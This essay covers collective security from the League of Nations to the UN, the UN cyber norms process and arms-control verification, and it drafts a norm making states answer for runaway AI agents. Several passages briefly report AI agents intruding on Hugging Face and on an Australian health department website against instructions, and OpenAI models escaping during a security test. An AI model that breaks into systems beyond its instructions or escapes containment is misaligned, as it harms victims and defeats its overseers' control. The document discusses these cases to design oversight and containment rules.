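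China had meanwhile moved its case to Article 15, under which the parties' votes did not count. On 24 February 1933, seventeen months after the explosion, the Assembly adopted Lytton's findings against Japan. Japan alone voted no, and a month later it gave notice that it would leave the League. No member had to do anything more, because neither side had declared war and the other members chose not to treat the invasion as the "resort to war" that triggered Article 16. They agreed not to recognise Manchukuo, which required very little sacrifice, and Japan held Manchuria until 1945.

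The League moved much faster in the case of Abyssinia, now Ethiopia. Italy invaded on 3 October 1935, and four days later the other members of the Council found that it had broken the Covenant. This time every member had a duty to act, and nearly all did. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* describes the measures that took effect on 18 November: bans on selling Italy arms or certain materials useful in war, lending to it, and buying its goods.

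*The Sanctions*, a dispatch from Geneva that October, reports that the League was ready to ban exports of tin, nickel, aluminium and chromium to Italy, while coal, crude steel, pig iron, copper and petrol were still set aside for "further study". The League had chosen goods exported mostly by its own members, because non-members could supply Italy with anything else. Winston Churchill, quoted in *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*, pointed out that aluminium was almost the only metal Italy produced in excess of its needs.

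Oil mattered most, because the Italians were fighting with planes, tanks and lorries against soldiers on foot. The League discussed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to its sanctions in November, put the decision off, and dropped the idea in January 1936 because it would probably be ineffective. In February a committee of experts reported that a universal oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to work fully. The committee said an embargo would succeed only if the United States, which was not a member, limited its exports to their normal pre-1935 level. If League members acted alone, Italy would just pay more for its oil. Britain's foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed oil sanctions again in March, but ministers in London and Paris blocked them.

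In *Collective failure*, Strang (2024) gives three reasons why the League left oil out of its sanctions. An embargo might have provoked Italy to attack League members, France wanted to keep Italy as a partner against Germany, and the United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil. American neutrality law did not let President Roosevelt impose an embargo, and American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. Even the rumour of a ban raised Italian oil prices, by 41% between June and November 1935 according to Ristuccia's figures, which made it more profitable for an outsider to supply Italy.

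Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that mineral sanctions would have forced him to retreat "within a week". Ristuccia's calculations make this hard to believe. The Italian army had stocked up before the sanctions began, and Italian industry could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept selling it coal. Ristuccia thinks Britain and France could have brought the Americans in if they had wanted to, but offers this as a personal opinion.

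The governments that led the sanctions against Italy also limited them. Smith, in *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, argues from cabinet papers that Britain led deliberately, though reluctantly, and that the League would probably not have imposed sanctions otherwise. According to Strang, ministers feared that doing nothing would lose them an election and that doing too much would lead to war. The boycott of Italian goods would have taken about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa after seven months, and the League lifted the sanctions in July 1936. By then Ethiopia had lost its independence, League members had given up trade with Italy, and Britain and France had lost Italy as a partner against Hitler.

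### Korea, Kuwait and Ukraine

When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. UN observers had toured the border days earlier and found the southern army deployed only for defence, so the Council had its own evidence. On 27 June it recommended that members help South Korea. The resolution received seven of the Council's eleven votes, the minimum then required.

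Since this was a recommendation, no member had to fight. Sixteen countries sent combat troops under American command. About 36,000 Americans died, as did more than 3,000 soldiers from the other contributors and far more Koreans and Chinese. The war ended in 1953 close to the line where it had begun. South Korea survived, but the coalition had also tried to conquer the North, which drew China into the war. The Soviet delegate had returned to the Council in August 1950, and the Soviet Union never repeated the mistake of staying away. That November the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace, which allows it to recommend collective action, but not order it, when the Council is deadlocked.

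The Security Council's response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 came closest to what the Charter's drafters had in mind. The Council condemned the invasion the same day and four days later ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq. The order was binding, and it hurt some states more than others. Twenty-one states, including Jordan, used Article 50 to ask for help with their losses. In November the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January. China abstained. Yemen voted no, and the United States cut its aid to Yemen.

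No state had to send troops, but more than thirty joined an American-led coalition, which freed Kuwait by the end of February 1991. The war cost about $61 billion, and other governments paid the United States roughly $54 billion of that. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Trouble with Collective Security* (1995) counts this victory among the main reasons collective security revived as an idea in the 1990s. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The Soviet Union was close to collapse and wanted Western help, Iraq had few friends, and the world's strongest military power cared about Gulf oil. In *The Illusions of Collective Security*, Lagon applies to such periods an older observation by the political scientist Earl Ravenal that the winners of a great conflict agree for a moment, and people mistake their coalition for a lasting world order.

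When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the facts were plain to most governments, but the next day Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that eleven members supported. The Council could still call an emergency session of the General Assembly, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. On 2 March the Assembly deplored the aggression by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. The resolution did not require any state to act. Acting under Article 51 of the UN Charter and national law, a coalition of Western governments and a few others imposed sanctions and sent arms, at a high cost to European buyers of Russian gas, while India bought more Russian oil than before. The coalition's help kept Ukraine fighting but did not make Russia withdraw.

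In these five cases, the international response reversed an invasion only when the invader was a middling state and the United States was willing to fight it. The Suez crisis of 1956 complicates this pattern because it shows that a stronger ally can pressure a great power into withdrawing. Britain and France, both permanent members, vetoed Security Council action over their attack on Egypt, but they withdrew within weeks because they needed American support for the pound and the United States refused it until they agreed to leave.

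### The dispute among scholars

Inis Claude, who wrote some of the most important books on collective security, sympathised with the idea but doubted that anyone could carry it out. In Claude's account, collective security assumes a "lonely aggressor" facing nearly everyone else, and requires states to stake their survival on a system whose effectiveness and impartiality they can't be sure of. In 1992 Claude recalled having concluded some thirty years earlier that putting the theory into practice was "not a possibility to be taken seriously".

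John Mearsheimer attacked collective security on similar grounds in 1994. He argued that the system requires states to trust one another, yet it exists because some of them will turn out to be aggressors. A state that gives up its alliances and relies on other members' promise to help will be in deep trouble if they break it, he warned. He counted nine demanding requirements, and the cases above show why several are hard to meet. Friends of the aggressor hold back, as France did over Italy. States try to pass the burden to others. Help comes slowly, and even the admired coalition for Kuwait took about six months to assemble. Democracies also want to debate a war before they join it.

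Betts (1992), in *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?*, warned that a system designed for a peaceful Europe could help to cause a war once conditions changed, by drawing distant powers into local conflicts. An older objection is that collective security works only where it is unnecessary. American Foreign Relations' *Dilemmas of collective security* argues that if the powers are united enough to agree on what counts as aggression, the problem will almost solve itself. Agreeing on a definition has been hard. A UN committee settled on one in 1974, after twenty-four years, and filled it with exceptions. But the objection is overstated, because agreement alone does not always stop an aggressor. A country with little crime still needs police for the few people who break the law, and most governments opposed Iraq in 1990, but their opposition did not make it leave Kuwait.

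Charles and Clifford Kupchan defended collective security on more modest grounds. They argued that critics attack an ideal version in which every duty is automatic, whereas real arrangements range from that ideal to a concert, in which a few great powers consult regularly and act when they agree. They also argued that an aggressor has more to fear when it expects to face everyone than when it expects to face only its neighbours, and that if the arrangement fails, the states with most at stake can still band together as they would have done without it. Mearsheimer had already argued that a concert is a different thing, because it follows the balance of power and its members never have to act against their own interests. Charles Kupchan and Richard Haass have since proposed a concert in which the small state with the hospital network would have no seat. According to Aspenia Online, its members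 would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, chosen for their power and not their values.

The Kupchans' fallback argument holds only if members maintain their own defences until they know whether the others will keep their promise. Maintaining armies for this purpose is expensive and looks like distrust. The common rules would mostly require members to maintain their own cyber defences anyway, and a hospital that patches its computers to satisfy a treaty is also safer if the treaty collapses. Mearsheimer's warning about misplaced trust applies more to a country that stops building its own defences because others have promised it access to their AI models.

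Ruggie (1995) used American history to answer Mearsheimer. After 1945, policymakers in Washington wanted the United Nations, NATO and European unification as well as a favourable balance of power, and realists consistently opposed them. This shows that a great power can want institutions, but it is weaker evidence that institutions restrain a great power that no longer wants them.

In *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support* (2025), Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar in the same realist tradition as Mearsheimer, argues that collective security "was never alive" if the term means that all the major powers renounce force and unite against any violator. He gives more credit to narrow agreements between rivals, such as the treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons, but thinks these are failing too. His verdict is hard to dispute under that definition, since even the interventions in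 Korea and Kuwait depended on states volunteering. But the definition concerns war, so it is less relevant to a duty to warn others of a runaway AI system.

### The arithmetic of the veto

When every member must agree, modest disagreement often causes deadlock. If five states can each block action, and each independently supports it in 80% of cases, the body acts in about 33% of cases (0.8^5). For the body to act half the time, each state would have to support action in about 87% of cases. By comparison, if action needs only nine votes from fifteen states, and each state independently supports it in 80% of cases, the body acts in 98% of cases.

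Governments don't decide independently, and the overlap between their objections affects how often the body can act. If all five object to the same fifth of cases, the body acts in the other 80%, but if each objects to a different fifth, it never acts. The League Council's votes in October 1935 were far from independent. If thirteen members each had an 80% chance of agreeing and decided independently, they would all agree only 5.5% of the time. Yet every member except Italy agreed within four days, because the evidence was overwhelming and Britain had made its position known.

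The bigger problem arises when a veto holder is itself accused. Suppose that 40% of cases involve an accusation against one of the five veto holders, which always blocks action against itself. The body then acts in none of those cases and in 33% of the rest, or 20% overall. If the accused had to abstain, the other four would agree in 41% of the cases against it, nearly doubling the overall rate to 36%. States could still ignore the decisions, as the vote on Manchuria showed.

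### When the enforcers are home to the danger

The most serious AI cases could well be those against a veto holder. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which would have to be among the main enforcers of any common rules. Suppose the OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's health department in June 2026 had scrambled hospital records, and Australia had taken the case to the Security Council.

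The Charter would probably allow the Security Council to act. Article 39 requires only a "threat to the peace", and in 2014 the Council applied those words to an Ebola outbreak, which had no aggressor. Washington could not rule the subject out by calling the company a domestic matter, because Article 2(7) of the Charter makes an exception for enforcement measures. Under the Covenant, the League's Council had to drop any dispute that it found to be purely domestic.

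Washington could veto any measure it disliked. Even without a veto, few governments would want to punish it, since Australia and most other rich democracies rely on American protection and software. The League's members hesitated to embargo oil because they didn't control the supply. Governments that tried to sanction the home of a leading AI company might lose the models they use to find flaws in their hospitals' software. A Chinese company's model could cause similar harm, and in that case Beijing would hold the veto and its trading partners would be reluctant to act.

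The company's own government is therefore the most realistic enforcer. It can search the offices, seize the records and stop the system without an army. Other members need to get it to act, which is easier if it has already accepted a duty to do so. Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a useful precedent. In it, the Security Council unanimously ordered every state to pass and enforce laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of private groups. All five permanent members could vote for it because it was aimed at criminals and terrorists rather than at any of them. Its weakness is that each state largely judges its own performance.

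### Automatic duties, majority votes and voluntary coalitions

An automatic duty to act gives the victim the firmest promise of help and gives other members the least time to find excuses. Article 16 worked badly because the duty depended on whether a country was guilty, which each member judged for itself, and because the required response was expensive. A duty tied to an event that anyone can observe would be harder to escape. If a member reports that its hospitals can't read their records, the duty could require the others to provide technical help and share what they know about the flaw, whoever caused the damage. Automatic punishment would be reckless by comparison, since it could fall on an innocent country.

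Majority voting suits questions of fact. The League Assembly's verdict on Manchuria and the UN General Assembly's vote on Ukraine both passed despite the accused country's objection, and both made it harder for that country to pretend that the world was undecided. Binding penalties by majority vote are less promising. The great powers would have to agree to be outvoted, and a power that loses a vote can leave, as Japan left the League. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, the agreement would no longer cover its companies' models.

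Voluntary coalitions have the best record of forcing an aggressor out. A common mandate helped the Gulf War coalition obtain bases, money and the consent of suspicious governments. But the leading state chooses which cases to act on, and the coalition offers little protection against that state. The leader may also stretch the mandate, as when Britain and the United States relied partly on the 1990 Kuwait resolution to justify invading Iraq in 2003. A mandate to disrupt a criminal gang's servers, for example, ought therefore to name the target and expire on a fixed date.

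A treaty can apply different voting rules to different decisions. It could make help and warnings automatic, let a majority settle the facts without the accused state's vote, and leave coercion to willing states under a limited mandate. The small state could then count on help to get its hospitals working again and would have a fair chance of an official finding about the cause. If the finding pointed to a great power, the small state would still have no assurance that anyone would act on it.

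## Agreeing on forbidden conduct: the record of cyber norms

Members of a collective security arrangement must agree on rules before they can vote on whether a government broke them. In 2015 the members of the United Nations accepted eleven voluntary norms for the use of computer networks, one of which is that states should not damage systems that another country's public depends on, such as a hospital network. Governments have since endorsed these norms several times, but some have kept breaking into one another's power grids and water systems.

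### How the eleven norms came about

Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* begins the history in 1998, when Russia introduced a draft resolution on information security in the General Assembly. The Assembly gave the work to small groups of experts whom governments nominated. They met behind closed doors and could issue a report only if all of them agreed. The first group failed in 2005, but groups in 2010, 2013 and 2015 succeeded. The 2013 report accepted that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers. The 2015 report added the norms. Three of them tell states what not to do:

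- damage another country's critical infrastructure, or stop it from serving the public, in breach of international law
- knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, meaning acts by which a state breaks a legal duty
- harm another country's computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks

The other eight tell states what they should do:

- cooperate to make networks more secure
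- consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard attribution is
- help one another pursue criminals and terrorists
- respect human rights online, including privacy
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack
- keep supply chains safe and curb the spread of malicious tools
- report vulnerabilities responsibly and share the remedies

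This list covers much of what the small state with the scrambled hospital records needs, including a claim to help from other states. But the experts called the norms voluntary. A later United Nations text recalls that the General Assembly agreed by consensus, in Resolution 70/237, that states should be guided by the experts' report. This is a political commitment, so a government that ignores a request for help breaks no law unless some other legal duty applies.

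The next group of experts broke up in June 2017 without a report. The United States and its allies wanted the text to confirm that the laws of war apply in cyberspace and that states may defend themselves against cyberattacks and take countermeasures. Countermeasures are responses to another state's unlawful act that stop short of force but would otherwise be unlawful. Cuba's expert objected that confirming these points would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival bodies. Russia had proposed a working group open to every member, and the United States had proposed another small expert group. Both bodies reached agreement in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms, and the expert group added about a page of explanation to each norm.

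A second open working group then met for eleven week-long sessions and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. The report added no new norms, and states could not agree on a checklist for carrying out the existing ones. It says little about AI, though according to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, it notes that AI has made malicious activity easier. The European Union and several developing countries had wanted to prioritize AI-related threats, but the United States and Israel considered a detailed treatment outside the group's mandate.

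The main achievement of 2025 was a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed without a vote that December. Each five-year cycle includes annual plenary sessions, smaller thematic groups and a final review conference. Decisions require consensus among all 193 member states, and EU Cyber Direct's *The Permanent Turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that this in effect gives each of them a veto. In the Security Council, only the five permanent members have a veto.

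### The Global Mechanism's first session

The Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López. Delegates made 324 statements about threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with few cyber specialists. They adopted an agenda but no new rules.

Much of the argument was about procedure. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a set of machine-made transcripts, records China's objection that letting the chair pick the topics with the most support would turn consensus into "a certain kind of voting". Kiribati feared losing months to such disputes. Its delegate asked the others to "consolidate before we expand", which meant carrying out the eleven norms before discussing new ones.

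Tonga described a real case much like that of the small state. In June 2025, ransomware locked its national health information system, which held the whole population's medical records, and its hospitals went back to pen and paper. Partners helped to restore the system. In 2026, Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly blamed an affiliate of a known ransomware group. Tonga's partners did roughly what the norms recommend, but the United Nations transcript does not show whether the norms influenced them.

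Delegates mostly described AI as a force multiplier for attackers, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute. They differed more over what to do:

- France wanted to examine how the voluntary norms apply to frontier models. It also warned of a divide between states that can use and assess these models and those that can't. A month earlier, Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models.
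- China said that new models had turned a theoretical danger into a real one, and proposed global standards and a system for testing large models. It criticised governance by companies or by a "small circle" of countries.
- South Korea said that frontier models had changed the threat since the 2025 report and asked for deeper discussion.
- New Zealand wanted the Mechanism to stick to AI's effects on cybersecurity and leave the rest to other UN bodies.

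The American statement on 21 July did not mention AI. France's request is the easiest to meet, because it needs no new agreement on norms. China's proposal could do more to prevent accidents, since a test might show that a model is dangerous before its release. But it would require companies, most of them American, to show their models to outsiders.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the next step, a week of thematic meetings, for 7 to 11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt will lead a group on emerging threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead one on the basic skills and institutions countries need to protect it. At the close of the UN session, López asked delegations for flexibility because the groups have no earlier model to follow. States have not yet decided how the groups' results will reach the 2027 plenary,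 where any member could still block them.

### A new treaty or the existing law

NAIIS (2026), a Russian association for information security, reports that Russia's delegation pressed for legally binding agreements in July and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices. In an earlier debate that Digital Watch summarised, Cuba and Nicaragua also called for binding rules, while China, El Salvador and Vietnam supported developing new norms. Switzerland, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea preferred to implement existing norms. The United States said in July that "a legally binding agreement is impossible" as long as some members are attacking others.

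Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law leaves gaps. All states agree that the UN Charter's ban on force covers cyberspace, but they disagree on whether a cyberattack can count as an armed attack and so justify self-defence. Some governments refuse to discuss how the laws of war apply, because they think doing so would normalize cyber warfare. A treaty could settle such questions and give a victim a legal claim. Opponents reply that negotiating one would set security back and cause confusion about existing law.

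The two sides also disagree about what a treaty should cover. *From Launch to Delivery*, a paper from the European policy institute interface, contrasts a "state-centric, authoritarian vision" led by Russia and China with a Western vision of an open cyberspace. Russia's list of threats in July included satellite internet services that, in its view, help to incite protests. A government that worries about censorship has good reason to read the definitions in a Russian draft carefully.

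If members' bad faith makes a treaty impossible, as the United States argues, it also makes the voluntary norms that Washington supports unreliable. Russia, which many other governments accuse of breaking those norms, has not explained why it would keep the treaty it argues for. The League Covenant was binding, but each member judged for itself whether its duty applied. A treaty would therefore help mainly if it came with a way to check compliance.

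Governments have accepted binding rules more readily when the rules target non-state actors, as with Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime without a vote, after a process Russia started. The convention requires states to outlaw certain acts by private people and to help one another investigate them. Participants in a discussion reported by Digital Watch raised the compromise of making some norms binding sector by sector. Hospitals would be a sensible place to start, since no government openly defends attacking them.

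### Did the 2015 pledge reduce Chinese theft?

Researchers can rarely test whether a cyber norm changes behaviour, because attackers hide what they do. A promise between the United States and China offers the best chance to do so. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover spying on governments, such as the theft of about 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which had come to light that summer.

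In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. Of these, 182 hit networks in the United States and 80 hit networks in 25 other countries. The number of intrusions under way fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, so at first sight the pledge worked very well.

However, FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Suppose the count stood at 60 in June 2014 and fell by the same percentage every month to 10 in May 2016. It would have been about 19 when the two presidents met, so about four-fifths of the fall would have come before the pledge. The real figures were less smooth, but the example shows that one would expect a large drop between 2013 and 2016 even if the pledge had no effect.

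Several earlier events could explain the drop. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant publicly traced a long series of intrusions to a Chinese army unit. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for cyberattacks, and by August newspapers reported that Washington was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies. Xi was meanwhile fighting corruption and reorganising the armed forces, which probably made it harder for officers to hack for private profit.

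The pledge could still have mattered, because Beijing may have begun to rein in its hackers when it expected to make a deal, in which case the decline and the pledge had the same cause. FireEye's data allow only a weak comparison with countries that had no pledge. The company reported an overall decline across the United States and the other 25 countries, which suggests a change inside China rather than an effect of one promise to Washington. But 80 intrusions over more than three years are too few for a reliable monthly comparison, and some of those countries soon obtained similar promises. Britain obtained one in October 2015, and the G20 endorsed the principle in November.

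FireEye's count includes only the intrusions that the company noticed, so it can't distinguish hackers who stopped from hackers who became better at hiding. FireEye itself thought that the remaining groups had become more focused and were still successful. The count also doesn't show why hackers broke in, which matters because the pledge forbids breaking into an aircraft maker to help a Chinese competitor but permits it to help the Chinese air force.

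Later American findings suggest that any restraint was partial and temporary. CrowdStrike, another security firm, reported attempts to hack seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks of the pledge, the first on the day after it. In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement, and the US trade representative reported continuing theft. The next month prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies in many countries and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. They came from a rival government in a trade war with China, though private security firms had also seen theft increase.

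Most plausibly, exposure, the threat of sanctions and changes inside China reduced the theft, while the pledge gave Beijing a dignified way to confirm a decision it was already carrying out. The pledge was still useful because it named the parties and the forbidden purpose, so American officials could later say exactly what China had broken. It also shows how quickly a narrow rule can become dated. It is unclear whether Chinese companies that distil American models are stealing trade secrets, and the pledge applies only if their government is behind the distillation or knowingly supports it.

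### Attacks on power grids

The norm protecting critical infrastructure has a worse record. On 23 December 2015, intruders took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies, opened the circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. On the same day, the General Assembly adopted the resolution asking all states to be guided by the new norms. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack on the electricity companies and others, but Russia denies responsibility.

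The wording of the norm makes it easier to evade. It forbids activity that breaks international law and that damages critical infrastructure or impairs its use. Malicious software that sits unused in a power grid has not yet done either, so a government can prepare an attack this way and still claim to have kept the norm. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, believes that states widely place such software in their adversaries' power, transport and water systems, and concludes that states often break the norms.

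On 13 July 2026 the European Union condemned Russian cyber operations against Ukraine and several EU members, and imposed new sanctions. NATO's governing council joined the condemnation. At the UN eight days later, Germany's delegate said that some of these operations could have done catastrophic damage to electricity networks or hydroelectric dams. Poland's delegate described footholds in the country's water and energy systems that seemed to be preparation for later sabotage. Russia replied that its accusers had offered no evidence and had not used the UN's directory of contact points, through which governments can question one another about incidents. France and Germany answered that they had used the proper channels.

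The strongest supporters of the norms face accusations too. Iran told the same meeting that its infrastructure had suffered more than 100 cyberattacks a day during the American and Israeli military campaign of February 2026. The American delegate replied, "I'm glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing," and did not deny the attacks. Israel said its actions had complied with international law.

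Norms were modestly useful in these exchanges because hostile governments could argue about evidence and proper channels by referring to texts they had all accepted, which is easier than arguing without any common rule. Norms may also have prevented attacks that nobody knows about, and they can shape the policy of states that are not in conflict. Oman, for instance, told the July session that it had built the eleven norms into its national cyber strategy. But on this record, a hospital has little reason to expect a norm to protect it when a determined state has a military reason to attack.

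### Writing a rule for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools and deciding for itself what to do next. The drafters of the 2015 cyber norms did not have such systems in mind. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a report for the Paris Peace Forum, recommends checking whether existing cyber rules can be adapted before writing new ones, and proposes a five-step method for doing so. It mainly argues that AI makes attacks faster and more frequent and lets more people carry them out, but leaves the attackers' aims and targets much the same.

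This argument holds up well for criminals and spies, even though the report appeared more than a year before Claude Mythos Preview. However, Rice and Lindsey Curtet cover only people who use AI to do harm, not systems that malfunction. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study, draws on cyber diplomacy for lessons on accountability and confidence-building in military AI. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the website of Australia's health department belonged to a company, so a rule for them has to cover civilian AI as well.

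The norm against knowingly letting others misuse a state's territory is a good starting point because it deals with harm that the state did not order. A version for AI agents might read:

> A state should not knowingly allow an AI agent within its jurisdiction to keep damaging computers in another country, or to keep intruding on them against its instructions. A state counts as knowing of such conduct once another state notifies it in good faith, or once the company running the agent receives an alarm. States should require these companies to test agents in isolation, record what they do and be able to stop them at any hour.

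The rule applies to states, which then have to bind companies through national law. The 2015 norm refers to territory, but an agent may come from a company in one country, run on computers in a second and take orders from a user in a third. "Jurisdiction" could cover all three, so the main duty should fall on the state that can stop the agent fastest. For a model that a company runs itself, this is usually the company's home state. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch off other people's copies, so the duty would fall on the country where the computers are. That country may be poor and have few specialists. In 2021, the experts expected only reasonable steps within a state's capacity and suggested that a state unable to act could ask for help.

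The draft defines the forbidden act by what happens to the victim's computers, because the 2015 wording would probably not cover an accident. Only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act in the strict sense, and in an accident no state ordered the AI agent to do anything. The draft also doesn't require intent to cause damage, since an agent might scramble hospital records while pursuing a harmless goal.

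The draft mentions instructions so that it does not prohibit all espionage. A ban on all intrusions by agents would forbid intelligence services from using AI to spy, and the great powers would reject it. The proposed wording covers damage but not spying carried out under instructions, which the pledge between Obama and Xi also left out. A government might try to excuse a spying operation by saying that its agent had run out of control, but it would then have to stop the agent, which makes the excuse less attractive.

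In 1949, after British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania had known about the mines. It held that control of territory doesn't by itself prove that a state knew what was happening there, but concluded from the circumstances that Albania must have known. The 2021 report of the UN Group of Governmental Experts says a state is expected to act once it is aware of a wrongful act or has been notified in good faith, but not to monitor everything on its networks. The report adds that a state can acknowledge a notice without admitting responsibility, which makes it easier to reply quickly.

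An intrusion by an AI agent may appear in the company's records hours or days before an employee reads them. If only a person's knowledge counted, companies would have a reason not to check them. The draft's time limit therefore starts when the company receives an alarm, even if its government has heard nothing. Governments may think this unfair, but they could fix that by requiring companies to report such alarms to them immediately. False alarms are a more serious objection, so a sensible rule would first require only a prompt check, then a shutdown if the check confirmed the intrusion.

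The last sentence of the draft, on due care, applies before anything goes wrong, because a company that can't stop its agent can do little to help a hospital once the damage has begun. The level of care required should depend on what the agent can do. A program that books meeting rooms needs few precautions, while one that can write exploits needs a sealed test environment and someone on call at night. Even careful testing can't guarantee containment, as OpenAI found when its models got out during a security test. The rule should therefore judge a state by the precautions it required and how fast it reacted, and not treat every escape as a breach.

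States could adopt such a text without a treaty or even a twelfth norm. The experts of 2021 explained the existing norms without changing them, and the Mechanism could likewise add an explanation about AI agents. This would fit Washington's demand that states carry out existing norms and give Beijing part of the AI testing it wants. The December group on emerging threats could discuss a draft. States would probably find the company's alarm the hardest point to agree on, because the United States and China would have to accept that their leading AI companies' records could put them in breach.

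## Checking compliance: what arms control shows

Governments that accept a rule on AI agents or on attacks against hospitals will want evidence that other governments are following it. Gathering and judging this evidence is called verification, and states have practised it most with nuclear and chemical weapons. Arms control talks have often failed over verification, even when the technical means existed, because inspections that confirm compliance can also reveal a state's secrets.

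### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect tests in the air or the sea from a distance, but seismographs could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying.

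A misunderstanding made agreement harder. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had informally discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets understood that Washington would accept two to four a year, while Dean insisted he had mentioned eight to ten. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept the supposed offer. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes this letter as the end of his absolute opposition to inspections, so he was making a real concession based on a mistake. Washington came down to ten and then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson reported, but Moscow refused to go above three.

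American and Soviet scientists had backed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record tremors without foreign inspectors. Khrushchev offered two or three. Kennedy replied that his scientists wanted many more. His science adviser thought even that many could not replace inspections, because the Americans knew so little about Soviet earthquakes.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, calls the quotas of three and seven inspections political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept; neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose, as an invented example, that instruments record 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. If ten of the tremors are tests, the chance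 of finding at least one is 27% with three visits and 53% with seven. If better instruments cut the list to 30 tremors, three visits would have a 10% chance of finding a single test. Real inspectors would start with the most suspicious tremors, but the example suggests that the quota mattered mostly for detecting a series of tests, and that better instruments could have helped more than four extra visits.

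Opponents of a test ban also used technical doubts to argue against it. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and what would happen to a country caught doing it. Scientific evidence narrowed the range of reasonable answers but did not settle how much risk was acceptable.

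In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Within weeks the three countries signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban largely ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, but the National Security Archive points out that it also made underground tests routine and so helped the arms race continue. Diplomats did not finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

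### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and often leave neither side safer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, since a state could prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect everything. But full access would also show the rival where the state is weak. A workable deal must therefore allow enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a decisive advantage in a conflict.

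Coe and Vaynman model this mathematically. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that the other side notices a programme that has not yet succeeded. New weapons always become known in the model, so a state that cheats loses the benefits of the deal with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Suppose those benefits are worth 4, trying to arm brings an expected net gain of 2, and *λ* is 0.1. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, cheating isn't worthwhile when the probability of losing the benefits is at least one-half, which requires *τ* to be at least about 0.44. If spies and satellites would notice only 20% of programmes, the state has to admit inspectors to make the deal work. Whether it can do so safely depends on what else the inspectors would see.

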